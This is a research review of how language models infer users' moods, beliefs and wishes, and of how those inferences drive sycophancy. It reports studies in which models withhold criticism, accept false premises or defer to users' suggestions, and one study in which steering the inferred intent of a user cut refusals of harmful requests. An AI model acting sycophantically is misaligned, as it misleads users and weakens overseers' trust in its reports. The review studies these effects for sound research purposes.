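Li and colleagues then added a description of the user's recent mood to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation. In both conditions the model replies to a user who has not asked for an evaluation, so the lack of a request cannot explain the difference. Averaged across the models, describing the user as lonely raised the share of withheld judgements in the conflicts by 12.9 percentage points, and describing the user as distressed raised it by 10.3. The effect was largest for Gemini, at 17.1 to 25.0 points depending on the mood, and smallest for Llama and Claude.

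With the opinion posts, negative moods mostly led models to take no position. In GPT-4o, distress raised the share of disagreements that changed to no position by 57.9 percentage points, although GPT-4o had initially disagreed with only about 38 posts.

Li and colleagues interpret the mood as a signal of vulnerability that suppresses criticism. But joy also raised the share of withheld judgements, by 7.8 points, or about three-fifths of the rise for loneliness. Much of the effect may therefore come from mentioning any feeling, or any personal detail. Testing a neutral sentence, such as one saying the user has taken up gardening, would help tell these explanations apart.

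When the user had mentioned feeling distressed in an earlier message, Claude withheld 16.0 points more of its critical judgements than when no mood was mentioned. This increase was significantly larger than when the system prompt mentioned the distress.

In a system with a separate labeller, the component that writes the reply would receive something like "the user has been feeling lonely". This experiment therefore tests how a label affects the reply, and a labeller that wrongly reported loneliness could deprive the user of some honest criticism. It provides no evidence about how a labeller infers mood from a conversation, because the researchers supplied the mood.

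### What this implies for a separate labelling call

The same models gave both the verdicts on strangers and the softer replies to users, so preference training had not removed their ability to judge critically when asked about someone else. This favours labelling the user's mental state in a separate call, with the model as an observer, over asking for the label and the reply together, as DialogXpert does.

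The inference has two weak points. Whether someone acted badly is a moral verdict on events that the post describes, whereas "distressed" is a guess about something that the text may barely show. A model could be frank about the first and still lean towards "calm" on the second. Also, a label that the user never sees is different from a reply. A model might label the user frankly even in the call that answers them, in which case separating the calls would gain nothing. Li and colleagues did not ask for a hidden verdict alongside the reply, which would have tested this. (The same switch of addressee can serve as an audit of a labeller.)

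### Judging whether someone has changed their mind

Making the model an observer can itself introduce error. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite objections and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. The delta is a reference label from the person whose belief is in question. Chen and colleagues built 3,016 pairs, each with two replies to the same post, one that had earned a delta and one that had not.

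Eight models judged whether each reply had changed the poster's view, both while playing the poster and as observers predicting the poster's reaction. Their answer, true or false, is an actual label of the poster's state. The models did not talk to the poster in either condition, so neither matches the user-facing replies that Li and colleagues studied.

The role-playing models did little better than chance. The best, GPT-5.5, matched the posters' verdicts 58.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models predicted that replies relying only on emotion would succeed 24% of the time. These replies actually succeeded 42% of the time, but they made up only 1% of the total.

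As observers, all eight models missed more of the successful replies and raised fewer false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reversed almost completely:

| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Playing the poster | Observing the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to a changed mind | 84% | 24% |
| Specificity | 25% | 83% |
| Wrong labels overall | 45.6% | 46.8% |

The labeller's signal-detection criterion was much stricter as an observer than in the role-play. Discrimination was very poor in both positions, with a d′ of about 0.3 in the role-play and 0.2 as an observer, compared with more than 2 for the invented labellers A and B. A designer could change this labeller's threshold, but it would still hardly be able to tell the two kinds of reply apart.

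Chen and colleagues suggest that the role-playing model gives in because the objection is addressed to it in the user's turn, much as a sycophantic model gives in to a user. An observing model is under less pressure and assumes by default that people keep their views. That assumption may do less harm outside the experiment, where successful replies are presumably rarer than the 50% in this dataset. Some replies without a delta may have contributed to a change of mind later in the discussion, so a few of the predictions counted as false alarms could be correct.

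In a tutoring or counselling system, this caution would appear as label persistence. The labeller would keep reporting a misconception after the student had dropped it, and the controller would keep correcting it.

### False beliefs that the user states outright

In the simplest test of belief attribution, the model reads "I believe that X" and is then asked "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) found that 15 models answered 54.4% of these first-person questions correctly, compared with 80.7% when the belief belonged to someone else.

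The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. On false beliefs, the older models scored 52.5% when the belief was the user's and 79% when it was someone else's. The newer ones scored 62.6% and 95%. GPT-4o's accuracy on the user's beliefs fell from 98.2% when they were true to 64.4% when they were false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

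According to a press release for the study (Nature Asia, 2025), the models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief. Sycophancy would produce the opposite error, since a sycophantic model would agree that the user holds the belief. A difference between judgements of users and judgements of other people is therefore not enough to show sycophancy. A labeller that made the same error as these models could report that a student does not hold the misconception the student has just stated, and a controller would then move on to the next topic.

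Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested 10 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families to look for the cause. They used 1,000 statements, half of them false, and 18 ways of expressing an attitude toward them. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 points lower for false statements than for true ones. The gap was 49 points for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember".

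For "I seriously doubt", the gap reversed, and accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements than for true ones. This fits the other results, because doubting a false statement is reasonable, and in each case the models were more likely to attribute an attitude to users when the facts supported it.

Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models often answer whether X is true instead of the question asked. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 42.9% of the passages mainly checked the fact. Those passages led to the right answer for 25.1% of false statements, compared with 75.8% for the other passages. Harder prompts could have explained this gap, so they also changed the instructions. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false statements was 48.3% with the plain question. It fell to 37.2% with instructions to check the fact and rose to 80.7% with instructions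 not to.

The models can mostly do this task, so a labelling prompt that asks what the user believes, whether or not the belief is true, should remove much of the error. About one false belief in five would still go unacknowledged. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models or beliefs held by third parties, so it is unclear whether the instruction would make models as accurate about users' beliefs as they are about other people's.

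They also reduced the attention from each answer token to the disputed claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised acknowledgement of false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at judging whether the same claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models showed little or no consistent benefit.

### When the user proposes the answer

Users often supply their own reading along with the evidence. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) asked models to forecast how 800 unfinished conversations would turn out, for example whether a negotiation would end in a deal. The outcomes depended partly on the speakers' feelings, which the text only partly revealed, so the forecasts drew on the speakers' mental states even though the models didn't have to name them.

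In some prompts, the user said which answer they favoured and asked for the model's thoughts. When the user's suggestion was always wrong, forecasting accuracy fell by 45 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 39 for Mistral 7B, 38 for Mixtral 8x22B and 21 for Qwen2 72B. On factual and reasoning questions, the drop was 16 points for Llama and 7 for Mixtral. Sicilia and colleagues suspect that forecasts are more vulnerable because the outcome is uncertain even with perfect knowledge of the text. The same would apply to unstated feelings, though all these models are now old.

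The experiment is only partly comparable to labelling users' feelings, because the user in it was guessing about other people's conversations and had no special authority on them. Someone who writes "I'm fine" is proposing a label for their own state, and usually knows more about it than the model does. A labeller should give that label some weight, but this experiment can't show how much is too much.

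A controller might protect itself by ignoring labels when the labeller is unsure, but only if the model's confidence still predicts its errors after a suggestion. The usual method, Platt scaling, converts a raw confidence score Z into a probability P that the answer is right:

log(P / (1 − P)) = αZ + β,

where α and β come from a small set of questions with known answers. Sicilia and colleagues' version, SyRoUP, adds two terms for each kind of suggestion k:

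log(P / (1 − P)) = αZ + β + γₖ + δₖZ.

The four kinds are no suggestion, a suggestion with no stated confidence, one the user is about 20% sure of, and one the user is about 80% sure of. The same raw score can then have a different meaning when the user has made no suggestion than when the user has confidently proposed an answer.

Sicilia and colleagues measured the quality of P by the Brier score, the average of (P − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. In the forecasting task, the score improved after suggestions, even when all of them were wrong. They take this as a sign that confidence estimates are robust to sycophancy.

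Part of the improvement is probably arithmetic. A model that is right half the time and always estimates 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25. If bad suggestions reduce its accuracy to 10% and it always estimates 0.1, it gets a better score of 0.09. The score improves because the model is now wrong almost every time, even though its confidence is no more informative.

Compared with a constant estimate of this kind, ordinary Platt scaling of the models' token probabilities explained at most 1.4% of the variation in whether forecasts were right. SyRoUP explained between 2.3% and 6.7%, depending on how often the users were correct. It explained 5.0% when users knew how reliable they were, but only 0.2% when their stated confidence was a poor guide. A controller that discarded low-confidence labels would therefore still act on many labels that merely repeated the user's suggestion.

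Reading the model's explanations would help even less. In a sample from Qwen2, only 1.5% of the explanations mentioned relying on the suggestion.

### Long histories and memory profiles

Deployed assistants may draw on weeks of conversation or a stored summary of the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students at US colleges, who made about 90 queries each. They asked five models for advice on 10 conflicts in which Reddit readers had found the writer at fault, and counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

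With no history, this happened in 30% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% from Claude Sonnet 4, 41% from GPT 5.1, 61% from Llama 4 Scout and 73% from GPT 4.1 Mini. A memory profile distilled from the student's conversations raised the rate by 45 points in Gemini, 33 in Claude and 16 in GPT 4.1 Mini, while the full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. In Llama, the conversations raised the rate by 25 points and the profile had no significant effect, but Jain and colleagues had to exclude 38% of Llama's conversation histories because they made it produce gibberish. Neither kind of history significantly changed the rate in GPT 5.1.

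The prompt that came with the profile told the model to personalise its answer, and this instruction may account for part of the rise. Extra text also raised the rate even when it contained nothing about the student, with synthetic conversations adding 15 points in Llama, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. This strengthens the doubt that loneliness caused the whole effect that Li and colleagues found.

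Jain and colleagues also had Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini describe each student's personality and political views, and the students rated the descriptions for accuracy. These descriptions are a kind of label, though they concern lasting traits rather than a passing state. Whether a model had inferred a student's personality accurately made no significant difference to how often it sided with that student. But when the models explained political topics, their explanations moved closer to the student's views only if they had inferred those views correctly.

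A model's reading of the user may shape how it frames politics, while its leniency in personal advice seems to arise without any such reading. The sample of 38 is too small to rule out a modest link between the reading and the leniency. If the mere presence of a history or profile causes leniency, a separate labelling call that includes the same material could bring back some of the pressure to be lenient that separating the calls was meant to remove. Jain and colleagues did not test the labelling of emotions, so this is a conjecture.

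### Training a model to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) changed the models' parameters instead of their prompts. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real chatbot conversations in a warmer style with the same content, then fine-tuned Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. Both the warm and the original models then answered questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

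The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The difference was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. It was only 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model, which would be surprising if warm models simply tried to please users who flatter them.

To check whether fine-tuning in general had caused the rise in errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. This contrast makes warmth the most likely cause, though the two styles may also differ in other ways.

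The models answered factual questions and did not judge the user's state, but the result still supports one step in the argument about labellers. Training only on conversational style altered the models' parameters enough to change what they presented as true, and a separate labelling call would use those same parameters.

It is less clear whether the change would affect a label. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A request for a one-word label may be more like those tests than like a chat. But the warm models also made more mistakes on plain questions that contained no feelings or beliefs.

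Asking for warmth in the system prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect than training for it, but it still lowered accuracy by up to 14 points in Qwen 32B and 12 in Llama 70B when the user stated a wrong belief. A developer who uses a warm persona for the replies therefore has some reason to leave it out of the labelling prompt, and a stronger reason not to use a warmth-trained model as the labeller.

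## Experiments on what models assume users want

A model might avoid criticising users because it assumes they want comfort. If so, the agreeable reply follows from a misjudgement about the user, and a labeller could pass the same misjudgement to a controller. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* by asking models what they assumed about a user and then altering the related activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

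### Asking a model what the user wants

In the open-ended version of the prompt, the model is told to list the three most likely "mental models" of the user, each with a name, a description and a probability, and then reply. One Reddit poster asked whether it was wrong to ignore supermarket signs that reserve parking spaces for groups such as expectant mothers. GPT-4o assigned probabilities of 0.5 to the user being annoyed at the signs, 0.3 to seeking justification and 0.2 to rebelling against social norms.

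In the scored version, the model rates nine dimensions from 0 to 1. Five cover the kinds of support a user might want: emotional support, companionship, belonging, information and guidance, and practical help. The other four are whether the user wants validation, wants objectivity, is right, and knows more about the situation than the model. These scores are state labels, but no separate controller used them.

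Cheng and colleagues took messages from six datasets. Three dealt with personal matters: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts by people in the wrong, and 800 messages about conflicts with others. The other three contained trivia questions, cancer questions based on a false belief, and ordinary chatbot requests. They tested nine models, but three small Qwen models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) could not reliably produce the required format. The scored analysis focuses on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B.

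"Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the open-ended answers about personal matters, appearing in 12–16% of them. For the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's answers and 27% of Gemini's. The word "validation" appeared in about a quarter of the answers about personal matters but only 2% of those about ordinary requests, so the models did not assume that everyone wanted it. These counts don't show that the models were wrong, because many people who describe a quarrel to strangers do want validation.

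### How the assumptions compare with other people's readings

For 90 of the messages, each model listed ten possible readings of the user, and crowdworkers chose the best of its first, fifth and tenth. They chose the top-ranked reading more than 40% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. They rated the accuracy of the readings they chose at 4.3 out of 5 for GPT-4o and 3.7 for Gemini and Llama 70B.

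Three annotators also rated the messages on the nine dimensions. Cheng and colleagues measured how well the models agreed with them by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a message the annotators judged to have a quality than to one they judged to lack it. Guessing gives 0.5. The three largest models averaged about 0.72, with about 0.9 for emotional support but only 0.60 to 0.69 for objectivity.

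AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot detect a constant bias, such as an extra 0.2 on every validation score. The annotators were also guessing what strangers wanted, and the study has no reference labels from the people who wrote the messages.

### What people expect from an AI

People may want different things from a chatbot and a friend, even when they use the same words. To test this, Cheng and colleagues showed crowdworkers 50 of the Reddit posts and 48 pairs of invented messages. In each pair, one message hints at a wish for reassurance ("This headache is probably nothing, right?") and the other asks for an assessment. Some crowdworkers said what kind of support the writer was seeking. Others imagined asking an AI system the question and said what kind of support they would expect.

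For the messages that hint at reassurance, 94% of answers in the first group were emotional support or reassurance, compared with 58% when the question went to an AI. For the Reddit posts, the figures were 68% and 54%. The models gave both sets of messages average validation-seeking scores above 0.72. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the norms of conversation between people and do not adjust for what people expect from an AI.

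The two groups answered different questions, which weakens the comparison. Someone may want comfort from a chatbot but expect only facts. A follow-up avoided this by asking annotators to infer the writer's intent from either "a message" or "a user message to an AI". The annotators again inferred more interest in information and practical help when the recipient was an AI, but they were still judging other people's intentions.

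The claim that models do not adjust rests on how high their scores are. A more direct test would have a model score the same message twice, once as a message to a friend and once as a message to an AI. A score of 0.72 also does not mean that 72% of users want validation, so Cheng and colleagues counted the messages for which a model scored the wish for comfort and agreement above the wish for information or practical help. The models still assumed too often that users wanted comfort and agreement. But a labeller that marked "wants comfort" on every message hinting at a wish for reassurance would match 58% of the answers about an AI and be wrong about the other 42%.

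### Assumptions over a long conversation

Cheng and colleagues also scored eight real conversations, each more than 500 turns long, from six people who had suffered serious psychological harm during delusional exchanges with chatbots. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores for the users' wish for comfort, company and agreement rose as the conversations went on. This rise may have been accurate, since the users may have wanted more support over time. Llama 70B's scores fell on these and the other dimensions, possibly because it handles long texts less well.

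In 180 simulated conversations, the scores for emotional support, companionship and belonging rose in all three models, and rose more steeply when the model could see its own earlier scores. Systems such as DialogXpert, which pass earlier labels back to the labeller, could therefore amplify a trend. Asking for the scores in a separate call from the reply made no significant difference, which suggests that separating the calls is not enough to prevent the rise. However, the published scoring prompts tell the model that it is the assistant in the conversation, not an outside observer.

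### Steering the replies along each assumption

To look for the assumptions inside a model, Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes, simple predictors that read information from activations. For each message, they averaged the activations at one layer over the whole text to get a list of numbers h. The probe then predicts the assumption score as

ŷ = v·h + b,

where training chooses the direction v and the constant b. They trained on 8,000 messages and used another 2,000 to choose the layer. There were seven probes for each dimension, three reading Llama 70B and four reading Llama 8B, which differed in the model that had supplied the scores. The probes explained on average 64% of the variation in the scores for the larger model and 50% for the smaller one. They did best on emotional support, with 91% and 77%.

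Steering replaces h with h + αv while the model writes its reply. A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it, while the user's message stays the same. A judge model rated the replies from 1 to 5 on three forms of sycophancy: emotional validation, indirectness (hedged suggestions instead of clear statements) and acceptance of the user's premises. The table records a change where at least six of the seven probes gave a statistically significant trend in the same direction.

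| Assumption strengthened | Predicted sycophancy | Emotional validation | Indirectness | Accepting premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants emotional support | More | Rose | Rose | – |
| Wants companionship | More | Rose | – | – |
| Wants to belong | More | Rose | Rose | – |
| Wants validation | More | Rose | – | – |
| Is right | More | – | – | – |
| Knows more than the model | More | Rose | Rose | – |
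| Wants information and guidance | Less | Fell | – | Fell |
| Wants practical help | Less | – | – | – |
| Wants objectivity | Less | – | Rose | – |

These trends show whether sycophancy changed steadily with α, but not by how much. For example, acceptance of premises fell consistently but slightly. Steering also had only weak, noisy effects on the trivia and cancer questions.

Strengthening the assumption that the user wants objectivity made the replies more indirect, the opposite of the prediction. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a less objective model is more opinionated and therefore more direct. The measure of indirectness may also contribute, because it counts phrases such as "you might want to try", which are common in balanced advice. Cheng and colleagues left this dimension out of the combined results that followed, so those results fit the predictions better than all nine dimensions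 do. A controller that passes on the label "wants an objective view" could get a more hedged reply instead of a more candid one.

### Whether the assumption causes the reply

Without steering, the scores for emotional support had a correlation of 0.62 with the emotional validation in the replies. Much of this could come from the messages, since a message from a distressed user could lead to both a high score and a gentle reply. The model also wrote its scores just before the reply, so it could draw on them as text. Steering leaves the message unchanged, so the message can't explain the resulting change in the reply. It shows that adding v to the activations can make a reply more or less sycophantic.

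The direction v could encode a gentle tone rather than an assumption about the user, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may capture correlated features of language or some unidentified cause. In addition, most of the probes predict one model's scores from another model's activations. A probe that predicts GPT-4o's score from Llama's activations shows that Llama encodes whatever in the message led GPT-4o to that score, but not that Llama makes the same assumption.

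The best direction for reading a concept may also be the wrong one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a family of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the concept, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives roughly Δμ, while a small λ corrects for the variation and separates the groups better. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and adjusted the steering so that every direction disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering directions were closer to Δμ than the best reading directions were. The lack of a consistent effect for "is right" may therefore reflect a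 poor steering direction rather than an assumption with no influence.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a model's judgement about the user can change its behaviour. The researchers asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about users in natural conversations. They then trained a pair of small matrices to compress each model's activations into 128 numbers and write them into a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation, so that the copy gave the same answers. This training selects a direction for its ability to change the model's judgement as well as reveal it.

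In Llama 3.1 8B, editing the 128 numbers changed 78% of the targeted answers about the user, compared with 21% for steering the ordinary activations and 13% for a random change. When Holmov and colleagues shifted the inferred intent from adversarial towards benign, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Random changes of the same size and changes to the user's inferred gender had much less effect. The experiment did not measure sycophancy. The direction for benign intent was also nearly the same as those for a trusting user and a friendly conversational style, so it is unclear which of these reduced refusals.

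The same assumption can lead to different replies. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports that differed in the motives they attributed to chatbot users. They then asked each copy Cheng and colleagues' questions about 300 requests for advice. The copy that had read about exploitative users scored users higher on validation-seeking, yet its replies were the least sycophantic. Its validation-seeking scores had almost no correlation with emotional validation in its replies (−0.02), compared with correlations of 0.15 to 0.35 in the original model and the other three copies. Apparently, a model is less likely to satisfy a wish for validation when it treats that wish as manipulation.

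Models may sometimes be sycophantic without assuming anything about what users want. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats factual sycophancy as an excess of models' normal tendency to take in information from the conversation. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that a user's stated opinion triggers sycophancy regardless of the expertise the user claims. If models deferred because they took the user to know more, claimed expertise should have made a difference. Both results fit the weak effect of steering on trivia questions.

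### Whether a model's answer reports its internal state

A labeller's answer, such as "seeking validation", may not match what shapes the model's own reply. Cheng and colleagues checked whether steering along a probe's direction also changed what the model said about the user. The stated score moved as expected for 17 of 27 probes on Llama 70B and 15 of 36 on Llama 8B. In the remaining cases, either the direction did not encode the assumption or the stated score did not reflect it.

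The form of the question also affects the results. Kumar and colleagues' suspicious copy gave validation-seeking higher scores than the other models did, but its free-text descriptions mentioned seeking validation for only 17% of requests, compared with 27% for the original model. An auditor comparing the models would reach opposite conclusions from the scores and the descriptions.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained a decoder, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. On real conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, while Llama was correct 56% of the time when asked directly. The decoder agreed 73% of the time with the gender Llama implied when asked to write an obituary or short biography of the user. Llama's activations therefore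 held information about the user that its direct answers did not fully express. Gender is easier to define than a wish for reassurance, so the result may not apply to what models assume users want.

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters rate their own happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness from 0 to 9 during conversations. Where ratings and probes agreed significantly, a probe applied to the preceding reply explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, while one applied just after the rating question explained 13.6%. The question changed the activations, and a question about the length of the last reply changed them just as much. The ratings also changed little when the question was about the user instead of the model. If this holds for labellers in general, a distress score could partly reflect the overall mood of the conversation,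 including the model's own replies.

A controller acts on the stated label whether or not it matches the model's internal state, so the label's accuracy about the user matters more for control than its faithfulness to the model. Faithfulness matters when the same model also writes the reply, because "wants information" might be recorded in the log while the model's activations steer the reply towards comfort. An auditor would then look for the fault in the wrong place.

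### Where the assumption comes from

Cheng and colleagues steered models that were already trained, so their experiments cannot show whether preference training made the models assume that users want validation. Training could have produced that assumption, which then made the replies sycophantic, or it could have changed the assumption and the replies separately. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could measure the assumption and the replies before and after preference training, then hold the assumption at its earlier level and see how much of the change in the replies remains.

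Recent studies of training data suggest that preference data contributes less to sycophancy than is usually assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human comparisons between replies. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a direction in models' activations associated with sycophancy to score preference data and the sample replies that models learn to imitate earlier in training. The two kinds of data scored similarly per example, and preference data scored higher for only one of the models, OLMo 3.

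Ordinary text can also change how a model judges users. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the copy trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the original model and the other copies. Those documents contained no ratings of replies, so a labeller can acquire a strong bias about users without being trained on what people like to hear. In this case, the bias was towards suspicion rather than agreement.

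Holmov and colleagues found a milder default. When they averaged the compressed representations over all conversations, the "typical" user in all three models was emotionally neutral and benign, though the models were much less confident that the user was neutral than that the user was benign. They attribute this default to the ordinary chatbot conversations in their data, where most users were probably calm. A labeller that uses such a default would miss quiet distress, just as one biased toward smooth conversation would.

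## How inferred feelings compare with what people report

A researcher testing whether a labeller leans towards "calm" must first decide whose idea of calm to check it against. Suppose a customer who is worried about a late payment writes, "Any news?" The message expresses very little emotion, and a support agent may read it as impatient. The label "impatient" would match the agent's reading and "neutral" would fit the wording, but both would miss the customer's worry.

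The best reference label depends on the controller's job. If the controller offers comfort, the label should record what the customer feels. If it warns users about rude messages, the label should record how a message comes across. There is no objective record of feelings to check against, so most emotion datasets rely on guesses from observers who read or watch someone. A labeller that agrees with those observers may be making the same mistakes.

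Self-reports come closer than inferences to what people feel, though people forget, choose words carelessly or prefer to look composed. In a test of sycophancy, a labeller that just repeats a user's "I'm fine" gets a perfect score if the reference labels are what users say in the conversation. Self-reports are a better check when people give them privately, outside the conversation the labeller reads.

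### What authors say about their own words

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the emotions people report in their own social media posts with those that others read in them. In the study, 123 social media users in the United States supplied 729 of their posts and ticked every emotion they believed each one expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Three annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race labelled each post, as did three who differed on at least two of these. Five models also labelled the posts: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini 1.5. The table compares each group's majority labels with the writer's, averaged over the emotions.

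| | Authors' labels that the group found | Group's labels that the author had also chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators similar to the author | 29% | 38% |
| Annotators different from the author | 24% | 36% |
| Five language models | 50% | 38% |

The models identified more of the authors' reported emotions than people did, but still missed half of them. Most of the emotions the models named were ones the author had not chosen, and people's labels were wrong about as often.

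All the groups did badly on "neutral". Authors often chose it for posts that contained emotional language, so a reader who relied on the language would report a feeling that the author did not. Other posts contained too little information for readers to infer what the author reported. One author ticked love, excitement and optimism for a two-sentence introduction of a pet dove. Authors labeled what they thought a post expressed, up to a year after writing it, so the labels may differ from what they felt at the time.

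For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events from people in the United States and Britain, who then selected the emotions they had felt and rated their strength. GPT-4o helped assemble each account from the person's answers to questions. For 500 of the accounts, five strangers read the text and tried to work out what the writer had felt. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the same task.

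Sun and colleagues scored the labels by F1, which combines the share of true emotions found (recall) with the share of named emotions that were right (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Averaged over accounts, the models scored higher than the human observers on negative emotions (0.64 for Claude and 0.63 for GPT-5.2, against 0.56) but lower on positive ones (0.49 and 0.56, against 0.62). The models often missed that people had felt hopeful, grateful or inspired. However, the overall shortfall on positive emotions depends on how the scores are calculated. When Sun and colleagues pooled the labels from all the accounts, Claude scored 0.54 and the human observers 0.53.

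A preference for smooth conversation should make a labeller report gratitude and hope too often, so these omissions are the opposite of what it would produce. They could still mislead a controller. If the labeller misses that someone who writes about losing a job feels hopeful about the next one, the controller might offer comfort when practical help would suit them better.

GPT-5.2 and Claude identified negative emotions less accurately when they were first asked to analyze how the writer saw the event. With their own analyses to draw on, F1 fell by 0.10 for GPT-5.2 and 0.06 for Claude, and both models also judged the strength of negative feelings less accurately. Sun and colleagues noticed that the models tended to use exaggerated emotional language in these analyses, which may have carried over into the labels. Giving the models the writers' own explanations instead slightly improved their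 estimates of strength.

### When experts prefer the model's word

In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), Shu, Joshi and colleagues compared language models' guesses with the words people had used for their own feelings. They collected about 33,700 Reddit passages containing such words, hid the words and asked 14 models to fill the gaps. GPT-4o supplied the writer's exact word 31% of the time, or 36% when the prompt included four similar examples.

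Its errors, like those of Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, often made the feeling milder. The models wrote "angry" where the author had written "furious", and "afraid" for "terrified". A tendency to keep conversation smooth would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary guessing, because milder words are more common and therefore more likely to be the hidden word. The models also overused "overwhelmed" and "ashamed", which would not make a conversation smoother.

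When filling gaps in text, the models also overused "grateful", often where the author had written "thankful", although the models in CAREBench tended to miss gratitude. This is probably because filling a gap requires choosing between near-synonyms, while reading a whole account requires noticing that gratitude is present.

Shu and colleagues then gave three emotion experts 213 passages in which GPT-4o's word differed from the author's in its basic emotional content. The experts picked the word that fitted better, without knowing which was the model's. A majority chose the model's word for 97 passages and the author's for 89, and judged both equally good for 5. The experts split three ways on the other 22. If they had no real preference, a difference of at least eight would arise by chance more than half the time.

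All three experts made the same choice in only 36% of cases. When they chose the author's word, their most common reason was that it matched other details in the passage. They were more likely to justify the model's word by its precision or its fit with textbook definitions of emotions. If expert judgement had been the reference label, GPT-4o would have been marked correct for many words that the authors did not use about themselves. The result doesn't measure how often the model was right overall, because the comparison included only passages where it disagreed with the author.

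### Looking calm and feeling calm

Observers who can see or hear a person have more information than someone reading text, but their impressions can still differ greatly from the person's own. Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as the labeller for a robot that hands objects to people. In the first study, Gemini and human observers described the emotions of people in 36 videos of a craft task. Hong and colleagues converted each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity between Gemini's descriptions and the observers' was 0.860, where 1 is a perfect match.

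In the second study, 40 people assembled bags of sweets with a different robot, which was made to stop too far away during some deliveries. They described their feelings after each delivery. Gemini's descriptions had an average similarity of 0.693 to these self-reports. Hong and colleagues conclude that the model is better at describing what an observer sees than what a person feels.

The comparison supports that conclusion only weakly, because the studies used different people, tasks and questions. Observers described what "the human is expressing", while participants described what they were feeling, and this difference in phrasing alone could lower the score. The scale is also hard to interpret, because in the first study an older system that produced lists such as "neutral person, scissors, chair" had a similarity of 0.771 with the observers' descriptions.

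One result fits a bias towards pleasantness. Hong and colleagues scored the tone of each description from −1 to 1 with a standard sentiment program, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's descriptions averaged 0.58 higher than the observers'. A gap that large means the model's wording was considerably more positive, though the researchers interpret the result as agreement with the observers' neutral-to-positive tone. Some of the gap may come from length, because the program's score tends to rise as a text adds pleasant words, and Gemini might write "calm", "pleasant", "engaged" and "content" where an observer wrote only "content".

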